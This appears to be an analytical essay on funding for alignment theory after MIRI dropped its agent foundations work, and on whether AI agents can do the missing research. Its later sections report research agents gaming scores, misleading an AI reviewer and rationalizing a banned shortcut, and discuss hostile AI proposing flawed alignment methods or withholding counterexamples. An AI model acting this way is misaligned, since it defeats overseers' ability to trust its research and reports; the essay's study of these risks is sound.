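Lack of money doesn't explain why MIRI no longer has a theory team. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and SFF added $1.6 million in matching funds. The $3.4 million total fell short of the goal but was the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

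These gifts total $16.3 million and have roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the money would support a team of five for 13 years. MIRI says it will be able to hire with more confidence and carry out ambitious plans, but doesn't mention agent foundations. Donors gave to MIRI as it is today, so the gifts aren't evidence that they would have funded its former research.

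FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, shows how much money is available for mainly empirical work. It studies how models fail under attack, how they deceive people and what goes on inside them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the main sources of FAR.AI's 2025 commitments. The nonprofit plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The money must also pay for a new governance team, fellowships for at least 20 people a year and a larger programme of events, so only part of it is available for experiments.

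In the same year, SFF recommended a total of about $1 million for AFFINE, Eisenstat and Payor. A preference for experiments explains only part of the difference. FAR.AI also had staff, managers and a plan for expansion. The former MIRI researchers hadn't agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so a funder who wanted to spend $30 million on agent foundations in 2025 would have had nobody to give it to.

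### New money in 2026

That changed when Resolution opened. Coefficient Giving has guaranteed it $108 million, nine times Transformer's estimate of what the funder spent on technical alignment and oversight in a year. The grant also avoids part of the milestone problem. Coefficient Giving chose an organization, whose research directors then decided to hire an agent foundations team, so the funder didn't have to judge whether Eisenstat's next theorem was worth paying for. The team still has to keep the directors' confidence, but the directors can follow the mathematics more closely than most grantmakers can.

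SFF has been giving more to theorists too. Its total for Eisenstat, Payor, AFFINE and Dovetail nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, though the whole increase came from Dovetail's grant.

The small funds are being reorganized. In August 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing it to spend more time on other projects. About $2.8 million of its remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar work, and about $0.9 million will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which is also part of EA Funds but has a new full-time team. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

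The new fund has about $1 million so far. EA Funds says grants will usually be below $150,000 and anyone, including individuals, can apply at any time. It wants to take risks on early projects and find ideas that funders hadn't thought to ask for. Such a grant would suit a theorist who needs a year to test an unusual idea, but would not support a long career. Technical AI safety is one of the fund's two main subjects, and EA Funds doesn't single out theory within it. The first report on the fund's grants is due before the end of the year.

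Most of the LTFF's last money will pass through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expects to distribute $15–25 million in its first round. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are among the donors. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If donors with $8 million and $2 million to spend both want to support a $100,000 project, they pay $80,000 and $20,000. This system could help theory, because researchers don't need to persuade a whole committee if one donor trusts an evaluator who understands their work. It also gives personal connections a lot of influence. A reader of the LTFF's announcement expected many grants to go to the evaluators' friends and former colleagues, and thought this was acceptable in such a small field as long as people acknowledged it.

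| Source or recipient | Amount | Share for theory |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $108 million guaranteed, up to $160 million | several theoretical subjects, along with experiments |
| FAR.AI's commitments in 2025 | over $30 million | mainly experiments |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | some, including work at ARC |
| Gifts to MIRI, 2025–2026 | $16.3 million | none announced |
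| SFF's 2026 recommendations for Dovetail, Eisenstat, Payor and AFFINE | $1.9 million | nearly all |
| Transformative AI Fund | about $1 million | first report due by the end of 2026 |

### People or money

EA Funds argues that organizations and the people able to found them are now scarcer than money. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give away. The former MIRI researchers fit this argument, since they reunited only after other people had built an organization that could employ them.

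More money would have let the Alignment Project fund some further research, though much less than its 800 applications suggest. It funded fewer than 8 percent of its applicants, but UK AISI made most of the rejections before the shortlist, when it was judging quality and relevance. It funded 59 percent of the shortlisted projects, and the other 41 projects would have cost about £18 million at the average grant size. These figures cover every kind of alignment work, so the shortage of good proposals for theoretical work could be more or less severe.

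Money is probably no longer the main limit for established theorists. Finding a second capable person for each of six small agendas would be much harder than funding the positions. At $250,000 each, the six would cost $1.5 million a year, less than 2 percent of Resolution's guaranteed grant.

Newcomers depend instead on fellowships and small grants. When that funding is short, there are fewer researchers a few years later. The Transformative AI Fund's starting sum would support only four people for a year at $250,000 each, or perhaps fifteen or twenty on modest stipends, and it also has to cover AI governance.

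Established theorists are also more exposed to one funder's decisions than they were in 2025. Eisenstat and Demski used to have separate sources of income but now share an employer whose only funder so far is Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it before other donors joined, most of MIRI's former theorists would be applying for grants again at the same time.

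## Whether AI systems can do the missing research

A field of twenty theorists might be large enough if AI systems could do most of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan. Developers first build research agents, AI systems that run experiments and write code on their own, and confirm that the agents aren't secretly working against them. The agents then help people align a slightly more capable generation and estimate how safe it is. If the new generation seems safe enough, it joins the research on the next one, and people hand over more of the work each time, so they would never have to align a superintelligence by themselves.

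### Proving, conjecturing and defining

Demski's work on tiling concerns whether an AI that designs its own successors will pass on its goals. To answer that question, a theorist has to define what passing on a goal means, find a statement about it worth proving, and prove it.

She might treat a goal as a score between 0 and 1 for every possible outcome, and call a successor faithful if each of its scores is within 0.001 of its parent's. It is then easy to prove that after n generations, no score has moved by more than 0.001 × n. But this still allows a score to move from 0 to 1 over a thousand generations, so the last AI might pursue what the first one avoided. It would be more useful to prove that an AI of some realistic kind can compare each new successor with the original AI, even when the successor is more intelligent than the AI that checks it, because small changes could then no longer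 add up.

Both statements may still depend on a bad definition. They assume that parent and successor describe outcomes in the same terms, which may be false if the successor has a better theory of physics. They also assume that an AI has a score for every outcome, but a trained network may contain no such scores. A computer could verify every step of a proof without detecting either problem.

### How good AI has become at proofs

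The evidence that AI systems can do research is strongest for mathematical proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A model generated the arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

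In October OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of the problems. At that rate, a theory group with fifty precise questions might get four or five answers, though nobody knows whether alignment questions are as easy for a model as the ones OpenAI chose.

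The quality was uneven. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

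Later that month OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program can solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof holds up, AI can settle major questions in complexity theory, the field that includes ARC's no-coincidence conjecture and the theorems about debate. Theorists with a precise conjecture in that field now have good reason to give it to a model.

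Researchers would still have to find out which argument the computer had checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct factorization and produced a valid proof. The Lean check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the proof they had submitted.

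They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper is stronger than its counterpart in the Lean code. This probably doesn't invalidate the solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's.

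A gap between the formal statement and what people meant by it would be more serious. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that by 20 September, twelve days after the announcement, there was no sign that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the official problem. Mathematicians can make that comparison because the Clay Mathematics Institute published the problem in 2000, but there is no official statement of what it means for a successor to keep its goals.

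A correct proof may also be unreadable. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Unreadability would hardly matter in a proof that a power grid's control software is safe, because the operators need only know that the theorem is true and means what they think it means. It matters more in agent foundations, where theorists often attempt proofs to test their definitions. Terence Tao made a related point about mathematics as a whole in an October lecture, arguing that solving problems is only a means to broader ends (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*).

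### Choosing what to investigate

There is less evidence that AI can find good questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions its model answered, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, a model can already produce many new questions, but Buzzard's reaction suggests specialists may not care about many of them.

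Two experiments with AI agents as researchers had very different results. In one, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents had a score to improve. The experiment covered ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattering users and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, checked the model's scores on several tests and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

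Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher, so the same budget would cover many more failed attempts by agents.

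Another part of the study more closely resembled the plan of using each generation of models to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on this data, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which received Anthropic's full training. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

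*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions without giving them a score to optimize. The questions came from two machine learning papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for running experiments. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

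The agents mostly failed through poor judgement. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments that couldn't show whether the ideas would work, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later criticized, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in much the same way.

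Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Both questions called for experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI's ability to do theoretical work. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. Still, a theorist also has to recognize when an approach has failed, often without an experiment to show it.

The scores probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Chen's agents did as well when they chose their own starting point as when they started from a researcher's idea, which suggests that they needed little advice about methods. But people had already chosen the faults and the tests. The agents also stayed close to published work, and 98 percent of their methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique. That is sensible for a fault that many people have studied, but there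 is much less published work on tiling to copy. Chen and colleagues contrast their task with eliciting latent knowledge, which they describe as hard to supervise.

### Work that people can't check

Pessimists object that it is unsafe to give an AI work that people can't check when its alignment is in doubt. A hostile AI could recommend a flawed way of aligning its successor, and anyone who could spot the flaw would already understand much of what they wanted the AI to tell them.

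People can check proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them, as ARIA plans to do in its programme, and this works well when people have already stated the right theorem. Checking doesn't help when the AI also supplies the definitions, because every proof could be correct even if the definition of faithfulness has a loophole in it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the AI isn't hostile. They call a task crisp if it has clear standards of success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Alignment research includes fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what an honesty test on one model implies about a more capable one. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so most of the remaining mistakes will be ones people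 miss.

The errors may also be related. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5 percent chance of being false, that chance is at least 5 percent. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system before that happens.

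Even with clear scores, agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, an agent tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed proposals. One agent wanted to imitate a test in its training data, which the rules prohibited, and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

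Debate might help people judge fuzzy work, though Bowkis and colleagues say existing versions lack a good way to combine related evidence. Irving and Pfau, two of the paper's four authors, co-founded Resolution a month later. Resolution plans to use AI in its research, so they evidently think these problems are a reason to be careful rather than to give up.

AI systems could also look for counterexamples. Once somebody has thought of a successor that describes the world in new terms, it is easy to see that it is a problem for the theorist's definition. People could therefore ask AI systems to attack every definition they consider, much as ARC's researchers attack their own proposals. A good counterexample would be useful even if it came from an untrusted AI. If the AI produced none, people would have to work out whether the definition was sound or the AI had withheld one.

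### Preparing the questions in advance

One commenter at first opposed MIRI's decision to drop its agent foundations team and drafted an open letter against it, which he never published. He thought the research might be critical and wanted it to be ready in case there was a period when AI could help with it. The recent results in mathematics support his argument. OpenAI could test its model on thousands of problems partly because mathematicians have been writing down open problems for centuries. Alignment theorists have some precise questions, including ARC's conjecture and UK AISI's lists, but much of agent foundations isn't yet in a form that a proof checker could use.

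The benefit of faster proofs depends on how much of their time theorists spend on proofs. If AI made proofs instantaneous, research would go about 1.4 times as fast if proofs take up 30 percent of the work, and ten times as fast if they take up 90 percent. By Soares's rough figures, twenty theorists would need 15 to 30 years to finish, and a 30 percent saving would reduce this to 10 to 21 years. The saving is probably larger at ARC, which already has a precise conjecture, than for Gillen's team, which is still trying to work out what a concept is.

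AI may also learn to choose good definitions, and human theorists would then save it less time by starting early. Chen and colleagues got more original proposals simply by having an AI judge reject the familiar ones, although the more original method didn't always work better. But people would still have to decide whether to trust the AI's definitions, and they would judge them better if they had already spent years finding out why other definitions fail.

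Developers can measure quickly whether a change makes a model more capable, while some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated research will improve capabilities faster than alignment. If so, the period in which AI is good enough to help with theory but still weak enough to be safe could be short. Theorists who wait until then to decide what to ask AI might spend most of that period deciding.
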